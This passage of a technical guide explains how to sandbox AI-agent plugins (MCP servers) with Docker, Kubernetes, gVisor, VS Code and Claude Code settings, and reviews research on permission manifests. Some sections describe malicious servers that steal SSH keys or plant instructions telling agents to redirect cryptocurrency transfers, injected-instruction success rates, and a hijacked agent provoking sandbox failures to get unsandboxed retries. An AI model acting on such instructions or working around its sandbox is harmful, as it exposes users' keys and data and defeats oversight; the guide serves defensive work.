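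Docker's older mount option, `-v`, creates the host directory if it doesn't exist, so a typo in the path gives Formatter an empty project. With `--mount`, Docker reports an error instead. A new volume takes its ownership from the directory at its mount path in the image, so the image needs a /cache directory that belongs to user 2001.

*Securing Model Context Protocol*, a post on Docker's blog, gives a much shorter agent configuration that runs `docker run -i --rm org/mcpserver:latest`. The post presents this as a first step. The command hides the host's files from the plugin, but it leaves the plugin on Docker's default network, which normally has internet access, and runs it as whichever user the image specifies.

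#### Who may start the container

Docker's background service, the daemon, normally runs as root. It will mount any host directory into a container, including the whole disk, so Docker advises letting only trusted users control it. It is safer to deny the developer's account access to the Docker socket and start the container through a root-owned script and a sudo rule, as with bubblewrap. Rootless containers, described below, avoid the root daemon.

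### A network with one exit for Tracker

Tracker needs its filtering proxy and nothing else. Docker can create a network with no route to the outside and attach the proxy to both that network and an ordinary one:

```
docker network create --internal \
  -o com.docker.network.bridge.gateway_mode_ipv4=isolated tracker-net
docker network create proxy-out

docker run -d --name tracker-proxy --restart unless-stopped \
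  --network tracker-net --network proxy-out \
  registry.example/tracker-proxy@sha256:DIGEST

docker run -i --rm --init --pull=never \
  --user 2002:2002 --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --pids-limit 64 \
  --network tracker-net \
  --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://tracker-proxy:3128 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/work/app,dst=/srv/work/app,readonly \
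  --mount type=volume,src=tracker-state,dst=/var/lib/tracker \
  registry.example/tracker@sha256:DIGEST
```

Tracker finds the proxy by its container name. If Tracker tries to connect directly to api.tracker.example, the connection fails because tracker-net has no default route and Docker's firewall rules drop traffic to other networks. This version of Tracker communicates with the agent program over standard input and output, so it needs no open port.

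With `--internal` alone, containers can still connect to the host at the network's gateway address, according to Docker. Tracker could therefore reach a development database that listens on all of the host's addresses. The `isolated` mode prevents this because Docker then gives the host no address on that network, as Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains.

Older versions of Docker also let DNS lookups leave internal networks. The daemon forwarded them through the host's resolver, so a compromised container could use these lookups to leak data. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-29018* lists versions 26.0.0, 25.0.4 and 23.0.11 as fixed.

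Containers on the same internal network can connect to each other, so each plugin should have its own network. A plugin that uses HTTP instead of stdio may need a published port. By default, Docker opens a published port on every host address, even if the firewall tool UFW blocks it. Publishing the port as `127.0.0.1:8080:8080` limits it to the local machine.

### The equivalent in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, usually across many machines. Most of Formatter's options have a direct counterpart:

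| Docker | Kubernetes pod settings |
|---|---|
| `--user 2001:2001` | `runAsUser: 2001`, `runAsGroup: 2001` |
| `--group-add 3000` | `supplementalGroups: [3000]` |
| `--read-only` | `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | `capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}` |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` |
| Docker's default system-call filter | `seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}` |

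A plugin's pod should also set `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. Otherwise, Kubernetes normally gives it a token for the cluster's own control interface.

Pods can connect anywhere by default. A network policy for Tracker permits only its proxy:

```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: tracker-egress
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: tracker}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
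  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: tracker-proxy}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 3128}
```

This policy also blocks name lookups, so Tracker's proxy setting should contain the proxy service's fixed address within the cluster.

Standard policies can match pods, groups of pods and address ranges, but not domain names, so the proxy still has to check for api.tracker.example. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* also describes several gaps in the protection policies provide. A policy has no effect if the cluster's network plugin doesn't support policies, and a pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while. Traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on is always allowed. A Formatter pod with no permitted destinations can therefore still reach services on that machine, which `--network none` would prevent.

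Some policy types other than the standard one can filter traffic by domain. Kubernetes' *NPEP-133* adds an experimental domain field to ClusterNetworkPolicy, a newer policy type for cluster administrators, and Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* documents a separate type for Google's clusters. Like Cilium's rules, the Kubernetes proposal can't distinguish two domains that share an IP address, so Tracker still needs its proxy.

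### User mapping and project files

A container engine can map user IDs inside a container to different user IDs on the host. Linux describes such a mapping with three numbers. For example, `0 100000 65536` maps IDs 0 to 65535 in the container to IDs 100000 to 165535 on the host. A process that runs as root (ID 0) inside the container then has no special rights on the host if it escapes the container.

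In rootless mode, the container engine itself runs under an ordinary account. Podman works this way when an ordinary user starts it, and Docker offers it as an option. The engine usually maps root in the container to the developer's own ID and takes the other IDs from a range that the system has assigned to the developer:

| User in the container | Host user without mapping | Host user with the mapping above | Host user under the developer's rootless engine |
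|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (root) | 100000 | 1000 (the developer) |
| 2001 | 2001 (Formatter) | 102001 | 102000 |

A plugin running as root in a rootless container has the developer's user ID on the host. If it escapes, it can't take over the whole machine, but it can read the developer's SSH keys. Running it as user 2001 inside the container protects the keys, because that user maps to host user 102000, which owns none of the developer's files.

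#### Why the project becomes unreadable

Suppose Formatter's container uses the mapping that starts at 100000. The file main.py belongs to host user 1000, which is outside the mapped range, so inside the container it appears to belong to "nobody". On the host, Formatter runs as user 102001 and its extra group is 103000. Neither matches the project's owner, group or ACL entries, so the kernel refuses access. Becoming root inside the container wouldn't help, because root there can't override permissions on files owned by unmapped IDs.

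An administrator can grant access to the mapped ID:

```
setfacl -R -m u:102001:rX,d:u:102001:rX /srv/work/app
setfacl -R -m u:102001:rwX,d:u:102001:rwX \
  /srv/work/app/src /srv/work/app/tests
```

If Formatter now creates helper.py, the file belongs to host user 102001. The directory's set-group-ID bit still gives the file the group proj, so the developer can edit it.

ID-mapped mounts, which Linux introduced in version 5.12, avoid the extra entries. The kernel translates the IDs on the mounted directory, so Formatter's files belong to user 2001 both in the container and on disk. Kubernetes uses these mounts for pods that set `hostUsers: false`, a feature that became generally available in version 1.36 (Kubernetes, 2026). Formatter should still run as user 2001 in such a pod, since files written by the container's root would belong to the real root on disk.

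That setting leaves the Kubernetes software on each machine running as root. A separate feature lets that software run under an ordinary account too, and Kubernetes (2026) moved it to beta in version 1.37.

Podman's `--userns=keep-id` option solves the ownership problem by giving the plugin the developer's user ID. But this removes the separate account, so only the choice of mounts protects the developer's files.

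Docker's mapping for its root daemon is off by default. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* recommends turning it on in a new installation, because doing so makes existing images unavailable. All containers then share one mapping, so two plugins that run as user 2001 inside their containers are the same user on the host. Docker Desktop has a hardened mode that maps root to user 100000. According to Docker's *Key features and benefits*, this mode prevents containers from sharing the host's network and ignores the option that would turn the mapping off.

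### Settings that undo the isolation

A single option can cancel most of the limits above:

| Setting | What the plugin gains | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| A mounted Docker socket | Control of the daemon, and through it the host's whole disk | Start other containers from outside the plugin |
| `--privileged` | Every capability and device, without the usual kernel filters | Grant the one capability or device it needs |
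| `--network host` | The host's localhost, local network and internet access | An internal network with a proxy |
| A mounted home directory | SSH keys, login tokens and shell startup files | Mount only the project |
| Secrets in environment variables | Every key passed in | Let the proxy add the token |

Mounting the Docker socket as read-only doesn't stop a plugin from connecting to it and sending commands. Docker's `--use-api-socket` option mounts the same socket along with the developer's registry login. With a rootless engine, the socket gives a plugin the developer's rights instead of root's, which is still far more than any plugin here needs.

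Docker's `--privileged` option turns off the system-call filter and the AppArmor and SELinux restrictions. Docker warns that a container in this mode can get a root shell on the host. People often add the option to fix a single permission error, when granting one extra capability would be enough.

The command that starts a container can pass in secrets without showing their values. `--env GITHUB_TOKEN`, with no value, copies the token from the developer's environment, and `--env-file` can pass in a file of keys.

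The command that starts a plugin often comes from the plugin's installation instructions, so users should check it for these options. One of the malicious servers in Zhao and colleagues' tests relied on such a launch command.

### Sandboxes inside containers

Suppose the agent program runs in a Docker container and starts Formatter with the earlier bubblewrap command. Bubblewrap has to create namespaces and mount file systems, which Docker's defaults block ordinary programs from doing. The kernel also blocks mounting a fresh /proc in a new user namespace if the existing /proc is partly hidden, and Docker hides parts of it to protect the host.

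Someone then has to relax one of the two sandboxes. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting relaxes the inner one, and Anthropic says its shell sandbox needs this setting inside unprivileged containers. Giving the outer container more privileges would let the inner sandbox work in full, but this is usually worse because it weakens the boundary that protects the host to strengthen one that protects only the container's contents.

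Running Docker inside Docker raises the same problem. An agent program in a container needs access to a Docker daemon to start a containerised plugin. Mounting the host's Docker socket in the container gives the program control of the host, and running a second daemon inside the container normally requires starting that container with `--privileged`.

Several arrangements avoid this conflict:

- **Separate containers side by side.** A trusted program on the host starts the agent program and each plugin, and connects them.
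- **Restrictions that need no mounts.** Landlock and seccomp usually work in an unprivileged container.
- **A virtual machine around everything.** Docker Sandboxes, a product that can run Claude Code, gives the agent a small virtual machine with its own Docker daemon. The agent can start containers there without touching the host's daemon.

### Ordinary containers, gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor is a container runtime that puts a second, smaller kernel between the plugin and the host. It runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the plugin's system calls and handles most of them itself. A plugin with an exploit for the Linux kernel would first have to break gVisor. Docker can use it through the option `--runtime=runsc`, so Formatter's other options can stay much the same.

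A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware that a hypervisor simulates. A bug in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host, although a bug in the hypervisor might. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, leave out most simulated devices to reduce that risk.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the plugin's system calls | The host's | gVisor's, which makes limited use of the host's | Its own |
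| Start-up time | Usually under a second | Usually under a second | Under 125 ms to boot with Firecracker, plus the plugin's own start-up |
| Compatibility | Nearly all Linux programs | Most Linux programs, but some system calls are missing | Nearly all Linux programs |
| What security software on the host can see | Each process | gVisor's own processes | The hypervisor process |

The Firecracker start-up figure comes from Anthropic, which also puts Firecracker's memory overhead at less than 5 MiB. Firecracker runs microVMs, and a general-purpose virtual machine with a full operating system takes much longer to boot. Start-up time is rarely the deciding factor for a plugin that starts once per session, but it matters more for a hook that starts a new process after every edit.

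gVisor's overhead depends on what the plugin does. Calculation runs at nearly full speed because it needs few system calls, but a program that opens thousands of small files can slow down a lot. Formatter may do that on a large project, so it is worth timing before anyone adopts gVisor for it.

On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine. A plugin that breaks out of its container is still inside the virtual machine, but so are the other containers, and the virtual machine can usually reach the folders that the user shares with Docker.

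For Formatter and Tracker, an ordinary container with the options above is enough if the plugins are reasonably trusted. gVisor or a microVM makes more sense for unknown code, or for a server that runs plugins for many customers. When Claude writes code in Anthropic's chat product, Anthropic runs it in gVisor containers on its own servers, where it has to isolate customers from each other.

#### What security software can't see

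Companies often install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. It can normally monitor processes in a container because they run on the host's kernel. When Anthropic released Cowork, security teams asked why their software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. The software was blocked by the same isolation that contained Claude.

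Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but its engineers say this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that runs plugins in virtual machines should therefore plan how to collect logs from inside them, or install monitoring in the guest system.

### Why Cowork moved its plugins to the host

Cowork's original design ran the whole agent in a virtual machine that had access only to the user's chosen workspace and Claude's configuration folder. Credentials stayed in the host's keychain. Local MCP servers also ran inside the virtual machine, so a hijacked server had no direct access to the user's other files.

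Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop and the local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. It moved the loop to the host because Cowork had been unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, since the code that Claude runs stayed inside the virtual machine. It moved the MCP servers because of the problems with auditing, dependencies and local processes described earlier.

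Moving the servers to the host removed more protection than moving the loop did, because a server's own code now runs there. A malicious or buggy server can read whatever the user can read, and Cowork's network allowlist doesn't limit its connections. The only remaining protection is the administrator's choice of which servers to allow, which can't stop an approved server from doing harm after a bad update.

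Not all three problems require giving a server the user's full rights. Separate container images would largely solve the dependency problem, because each server would keep its own libraries when the shared machine updated. Security software could monitor a container on the host's kernel more easily. A server that needs a local database could have access to only that database's socket. But Cowork runs on macOS and Windows, where Linux containers need a virtual machine anyway, and many of its users are office workers who don't have a container engine installed. Anthropic's choice is understandable for those users but a poor model for developers who can run containers.

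### Products that run each MCP server in a container

#### Docker's MCP Toolkit

Docker's MCP Toolkit, a beta feature of Docker Desktop, runs MCP tools in their own containers. The agent program connects to a single gateway. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway starts the right container if it isn't running, adds any credentials the server needs and forwards the request, according to Docker's *MCP Gateway*.

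Each container can use at most one processor and 2 GB of memory. Docker says servers can't access the host's files by default, so the user has to choose which servers get a mounted folder. Docker builds and signs the images in its own section of the catalogue and includes a list of the components in each. A signature shows that an image came from Docker and that nobody has changed it since, but the server's code could still be harmful.

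The Toolkit can also let an agent find and add new servers during a conversation. This weakens the user's control, because a hijacked agent could add a tool the user never considered. A team that has reviewed a fixed set of plugins should turn this feature off.

#### ToolHive

ToolHive, an open-source tool from the company Stacklok, sets up a network much like Tracker's. It gives each server an internal network, with a proxy container for web traffic and another container for name lookups. Only those helper containers connect to the outside. Stacklok's *Network isolation* says this has been the default since version 0.30.1. A network profile for Tracker would be:

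```
{
  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "insecure_allow_all": false,
      "allow_host": ["api.tracker.example"],
      "allow_port": [443]
    }
  }
}
```

The administrator would start Tracker with this file:

```
thv run --isolate-network --permission-profile tracker.json \
  --volume /srv/work/app:/srv/work/app:ro \
  registry.example/tracker@sha256:DIGEST
```

The profile is essential because without one, ToolHive uses the server's profile from its registry, or allows web connections to any outside host if the registry has none. The registry's profile for the GitHub server allows all of GitHub's subdomains, which is convenient, but an attacker could receive data at some of them.

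By default, ToolHive's proxy blocks connections to the host machine even when it allows every other destination. The `--allow-docker-gateway` option removes that block for every port, so it exposes much more than the one database a plugin may need. Servers that use protocols other than HTTP and HTTPS can't connect through the proxy, and Stacklok suggests turning off network isolation for them. For a database plugin, a mounted socket or a relay to one address would keep more of the protection.

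Setting `--isolate-network` explicitly is worthwhile even though isolation is the default, because ToolHive then won't start the server if someone later adds `--network host`. Without the explicit option, ToolHive drops the isolation, logs a warning and starts the server anyway.

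## Writing, enforcing and testing a plugin's permissions

Bubblewrap commands, systemd units and ToolHive profiles all enforce a policy that someone has to write, listing the files, hosts and secrets a plugin may use. A plugin can still do harm if the policy is too broad, even when the sandbox enforces it perfectly. A policy that is too narrow breaks the plugin, and a developer in a hurry may then turn the sandbox off.

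### Where a policy comes from

A plugin's author can publish a permission manifest, a file that declares what access the plugin needs. Even honest authors have a reason to request too much, since users complain when a permission is missing and extra permissions cause the author no trouble. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a file tool that has access to the whole home directory when it needs only one project folder. It also describes plugins that gain permissions with new features and keep them after those features are removed. Enforcing the manifest still helps, even against a malicious author. A formatter has no obvious need for network access, so a user who sees it in the manifest has a reason to refuse it, and if the manifest leaves it out, the formatter stays offline.

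The user knows which project the plugin should work on, so they are the right person to choose the directory. But they seldom read the plugin's code, and a permission request usually interrupts something they want to finish.

An administrator can apply one policy to every machine and knows which data must not leave the company. But they can't know in detail what fifty plugins need, and they may write generous rules because those lead to fewer requests for exceptions.

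A policy can also come from examining the plugin. The tool in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) searches a server's code for signs that it runs commands or writes files, can check the findings in a sandboxed run, and recommends container and file limits. Watching a plugin run misses functions that it rarely uses. For example, Tracker might contact a second server only when a ticket has an attachment. Worse, a policy copied from a malicious plugin's behaviour permits its malicious actions. The analyser in *My Credentials, Please* (2026) starts more safely, by inferring a file policy for each tool from its description and configuration. It then tests the tool against that policy with fake credentials.

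For Formatter, an administrator can remove any permissions that formatting doesn't need from the author's manifest and set what remains as an upper limit. The developer can then choose which project Formatter may access within that limit.

### AgentBound: manifests for MCP servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives MCP servers manifests like those of Android apps and enforces them with containers. To choose the permissions, the researchers took 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched each to Android permissions. They dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone, merged overlapping ones, and added desktop ones such as reading environment variables. The final set covers files, system functions, the network, peripherals such as cameras, and a few other things such as location and the clipboard.

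Formatter's manifest would contain a short description and two capabilities, `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.filesystem.write`. It wouldn't name the project; the user approves a directory and chooses read-only or read-write access when the server starts. AgentBound stops the launch if the agent program requests something the manifest doesn't cover. Authors can include values that never change, so Tracker's manifest could name api.tracker.example.

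AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container with only the approved directories and environment variables. Inside the container, it installs the server's package, looks up the addresses of the permitted hosts, allows those addresses in the firewall and blocks all other traffic. Like other address-based rules, these also allow traffic to any site that shares a permitted address. The package is installed before the firewall starts blocking traffic, so a malicious installation script might be able to send out the mounted files. AgentBound has detailed controls only for files, environment variables and the network. It can only allow or block other resources, such as the camera, for the container as a whole.

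#### How accurate the generated manifests were

Few servers have manifests, so the researchers had language models write them. They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in the PulseMCP directory and could use 296. GPT-5 mini drafted five manifests for each server from its code and documentation, and GPT-5 merged the drafts into one. They found that 83.1% of servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% wrote files. Generating the manifests cost $99.25, including a comparison run with Android's full permission list.

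The researchers then asked the developers of 96 servers to check their manifests, and 74% never answered. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on the 21 manifests that developers either accepted (17) or rejected (four). One developer objected that the server used only web services and didn't need to read files. No developer reported a missing capability, so the paper reports 100% recall, but a reply such as "It's accurate, thanks" doesn't show how closely the developer checked the manifest.

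Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated versions agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.5%) and matched completely for 28 servers. Even an empty manifest would have agreed on roughly 80% of entries, because a typical server needs only about three of the 17 capabilities they checked. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the generator had left out, which casts doubt on the 100% recall. An omission would normally break a plugin rather than expose the user, but a person still has to review each manifest.

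#### What AgentBound blocked

The researchers built one malicious server that steals an SSH key and took 14 others from two public collections:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Steal an SSH key, no sandbox | The server sends the key out |
| The same, with the network blocked | The server reads the key but can't send it |
| The same, with file access restricted too | The server can't read the key |
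| Map and weather servers that switch to an attacker's host | Blocked |
| A time server whose description tells the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers | Not blocked |
| A WeChat server open to SQL injection, which smuggles in database commands | Not blocked |
| Ten deliberately vulnerable practice servers | Six blocked, one partly blocked, three not blocked |

The attacks that got through either stayed within the server's permissions or manipulated the model without touching files or the network.

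Sandboxing added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to the start-up time of five servers on macOS and Debian. Once the servers were running, reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable or fetching a page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on macOS and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Debian. The start-up figures exclude downloading and installing packages, so a first launch takes longer.

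#### What the evaluation leaves out

The researchers wrote or checked the manifests for these attacks, and one tester granted the permissions. The results therefore show that a correct policy blocks many attacks, but not that ordinary users would choose one. The evaluation didn't run the 296 servers under their generated manifests, so nobody knows how many would still work. It also didn't test the generator on a malicious package, whose documentation could contain instructions for the model that writes the manifest. The design relies on Docker and the Linux kernel, and none of the tests tried to break out of the container.

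Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, generated 91 variants of malicious tools and tested them against a destination allowlist. The allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's host but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. In one attack, a validly signed text-recognition tool kept a document from an earlier call and added it to its next request to a service it was allowed to use.

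They fix this by running each call in fresh copies of the tool, each of which receives only the data that its destination may see. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs. The method requires a much more detailed policy than any sandbox in the earlier sections, because every document needs a label and every label needs a rule for who may receive the documents that carry it.

### VS Code's settings for each server

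VS Code can sandbox individual MCP servers that use the stdio transport. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* limits the feature to macOS and Linux, and it is off until a server's entry sets `sandboxEnabled`. A configuration for the two example plugins could be:

```
{
  "servers": {
    "formatter": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "/opt/formatter/bin/formatter",
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
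      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": {
          "allowWrite": ["/srv/work/app/src", "/srv/work/app/tests"]
        }
      }
    },
    "tracker": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "/opt/tracker/bin/tracker",
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": { "allowWrite": ["/srv/work/tracker-state"] },
        "network": { "allowedDomains": ["api.tracker.example"] }
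      }
    }
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["${userHome}"] }
  }
}
```

VS Code applies permissions to write or connect only inside a server's own entry, not at the top level, so one careless line can't widen access for every server. Denials work in both places, so the last block hides the home directory from both plugins. But a top-level denial doesn't affect a server that lacks `sandboxEnabled`.

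The sandbox has no setting that limits reading to listed paths, so the user has to list what to hide. It also doesn't switch accounts, which is why Tracker's state is in a directory that the developer's account can write to. Formatter's entry lists no domains, which should keep Formatter offline. This needs to be tested, especially because a different VS Code sandbox, used for Copilot sessions, allows outgoing connections by default.

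The portable `.mcp.json` format doesn't support these settings. A team that moves Formatter's entry there to share it with other agent programs loses the limits.

### Approving tool calls automatically

When a user turns on the sandbox for a server, VS Code also stops asking for confirmation before the agent calls that server's tools.

There is a good case for fewer permission prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. After it added a sandbox for shell commands, prompts fell by 84%. The approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. But a person who has already approved many requests is a weak defence against a harmful one, and the sandbox applies the same limits every time.

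Prompts and sandboxes do different jobs, however. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, approval determines whether an action may run without confirmation, and sandboxing determines what a process can reach while it runs. Tracker's sandbox limits allow it to delete every ticket at api.tracker.example, but a prompt that names the deletion gives the user a chance to stop it.

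Agents can't be relied on to refuse such requests. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers and planted malicious instructions during their tasks. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average across four models, including GPT-5. On average, they succeeded 79.05% of the time against agents that planned all their steps in advance and 90.55% against agents that chose each step as they went. The agents had no added defences, and newer models may resist better, but the tools were acting within their permissions.

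Automatic approval suits Formatter, whose changes the developer can review and undo with Git. Tracker changes records on someone else's server, so a person should confirm its deletions and bulk edits. To keep those confirmations in VS Code while still sandboxing Tracker, a developer can leave `sandboxEnabled` off and name a bubblewrap script as Tracker's command. Claude Code users can sandbox shell commands and still keep the regular prompts. Even in the sandbox's automatic mode, they can require confirmation for particular commands, such as `git push`.

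### Who may widen a policy

#### Files in the repository

Keeping project settings in the repository is convenient, but anyone who can commit to it could then loosen the limits for everyone who opens the repository. Settings in a repository should therefore be able to add restrictions but not remove any.

Claude Code follows this rule only partly by default. A repository can't turn off file isolation, but it can list commands to run outside the sandbox. If an administrator forbids unsandboxed commands through managed settings, which users can't override, Anthropic says Claude Code ignores every repository setting that loosens the sandbox and still applies the repository's denials. This requires version 2.1.285 or later.

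Configuration also must not run before the user has decided to trust the folder. A user who opens a stranger's project to read it hasn't agreed to run its code, as Claude Code's early hooks showed. According to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, VS Code opens untrusted folders in Restricted Mode, where project code doesn't run automatically and agents don't run at all. Theia IDE, another code editor, likewise prevents MCP servers from starting automatically in untrusted folders.

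After the user trusts a folder, VS Code can start the MCP servers listed in its `.vscode/mcp.json` without another prompt, so it is best to read that file before trusting the folder. For a server defined in the user's profile, VS Code can show a separate trust prompt and show it again when the server's configuration changes, so the profile is the better place for Formatter's entry.

#### The agent

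An agent can ask for wider access too. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, a person or a second model approves the retry, or it runs without approval. A rule that already allows the command also allows the unsandboxed retry. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes this option. Plugin launchers shouldn't offer a similar retry, because a hijacked agent could cause a failure on purpose and then recommend running the plugin outside the sandbox.

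#### Administrators

In Claude Code, an administrator's managed yes-or-no setting overrides the developer's. But Claude Code merges lists from different sources, so a developer can add a readable directory or a permitted domain unless the administrator also locks that list.

These settings cover shell commands, so plugins need their own control. If an administrator installs `managed-mcp.json`, users can't add other MCP servers, even through a Claude Code plugin. The file's entry for Formatter can name a root-owned script that starts Formatter in its sandbox, so users can't substitute the unsandboxed program.

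A looser alternative is an allowlist of servers. Users can extend it in their own settings unless the administrator sets `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. The entries should match commands or web addresses, because a user can give any server an approved name. Anthropic says a command must match its entry in every argument, but environment variables aren't checked, and some of them change what code a program loads. If an approved command downloads the newest release, the entry also permits whatever the next release contains.

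VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes similar lists for Copilot and a diagnostic command that shows which value is in force and where it came from. In Claude Code, an administrator can check that exclusive control is working by trying to add an unapproved server, which should fail.

Such rules apply only to the program that reads them. For example, Claude and Codex can't enforce Copilot's managed controls, so VS Code disables both agents by default where those controls apply. The limits set by a separate user account or a systemd unit apply to the plugin whichever agent program connects to it.

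### When the sandbox can't start

A sandbox may be unavailable because a package is missing, the operating system doesn't support it, or a container blocks the features it needs. By default, Claude Code then runs shell commands without a sandbox. If `failIfUnavailable` is set to true, it exits at startup instead. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, a shell using Copilot's local sandbox fails with an error if the machine can't enforce the requested policy.

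Starting a program without its sandbox keeps people working, and a vendor with millions of users will get complaints about every program that doesn't start. But this removes the protection on the machines where something is wrong, and permissions written for a sandboxed program may be far too broad for an unsandboxed one. The risk is greater if automatic approval stays on.

A plugin launcher should refuse to start a plugin if it can't apply the sandbox. When Formatter doesn't start, the developer can format the file by hand or fix the missing package, but nobody may notice for months if it starts without limits. The error should name the missing feature, because people are more likely to remove the sandbox if the error is vague. Organizations whose machines run different operating systems also need to plan for refusals. For example, Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so `failIfUnavailable`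 stops it from starting there.

### A test plan for Formatter and Tracker

The most reliable way to check a policy is to run a small test program in place of the plugin and have it try actions the policy forbids. Unlike systemd's exposure score, this test shows whether the limits match what the plugin needs.

The tester prepares a decoy key in the developer's home directory, a web server on another machine, here called probe.example, and a test service on port 8000 of the local machine. This script then replaces Formatter's program in the bubblewrap command:

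```
#!/bin/sh
cat /home/dev/decoy-key
touch /srv/work/app/src/probe
touch /srv/work/app/probe
curl -m 5 --noproxy '*' http://probe.example/
curl -m 5 --noproxy '*' http://127.0.0.1:8000/
[ "$1" = child ] || sh "$0" child
```

The last line repeats every attempt from a child process, because a control that covers only the first program is easy to escape. A few more lines cover the other attempts in this table:

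| Attempt | Formatter | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Read the decoy key | Fails | Fails |
| Write to src | Succeeds | Fails |
| Write to the top of the project or to .git/hooks | Fails | Fails |
| Write to Tracker's state directory | Fails | Succeeds |
| Contact api.tracker.example | Fails | Succeeds through the proxy |
| Contact probe.example directly | Fails | Fails |
| Ask the proxy for probe.example | Fails, as it has no proxy | Fails with a 403 error |
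| Reach the test service on the host | Fails | Fails |
| Repeat everything from a child process | Same results | Same results |

The tester should first run the script as the developer without a sandbox, where every line should succeed. Without this run, a failed connection in the sandbox may only mean that the test server is down. A second decoy outside the home directory, readable by every account, shows whether the sandbox hides files that ordinary permissions would expose. The log on probe.example should contain no requests from the sandboxed runs.

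The test program must start the same way as the plugin. Anthropic similarly warns that a command the user types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so the test works only if Claude runs the command.

The tester then puts the real plugin back and makes two requests through the agent. Formatter should succeed in formatting a file in src and fail to format the decoy key. Testing the allowed request is as important as testing the forbidden one, as the mount-order mistake in Aegis showed.

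### Testing again after updates

The tests take a few minutes, so a script can run them after every change to the policy and every update to the plugin, the agent program or the operating system. Updates to the agent program are easy to forget. In version 2.1.305, for example, Claude Code stopped checking some servers in `managed-mcp.json` against the allowlist. Anthropic warns that a server the allowlist used to block can start loading without notice after the upgrade.

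An update is also the time to remove permissions. If Tracker no longer downloads attachments, its proxy no longer needs access to the attachment server. If a new release needs more access, someone should approve the addition before the release runs.

VS Code waits two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension (GitHub, 2026). That gives others a little time to spot a bad release, but most teams need longer to test one. The delay also doesn't cover an MCP server whose launch command fetches the newest version. A release that passes its tests can still be harmful, because hidden code like the document-stealing tool's can stay within every limit.

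### Recording what the sandbox refused

The proxy's log covers refused connections, but refused file access is harder to record. Under bubblewrap, a plugin that tries to open a hidden file gets an ordinary "No such file or directory" error, and the system logs nothing. When a plugin has its own account, Linux's audit system can record the plugin's failed attempts to open files, and nftables can log a packet before rejecting it. Besides the details that the proxy logs, each record should include the plugin's version, the process and any file path. The plugin must not be able to edit the log.

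Some refusals are harmless, such as when a language runtime is denied access to an optional configuration file. After a week of normal use, the expected refusals are known, so a new one after an update stands out.

A person should see these records, not only the agent. Claude Code includes the blocked host in a failed command's result, which helps Claude explain the problem but may also prompt it to look for a way around the block. No tool should turn refusals into permissions automatically, because Formatter could then gain access to an SSH key just by trying to read it.
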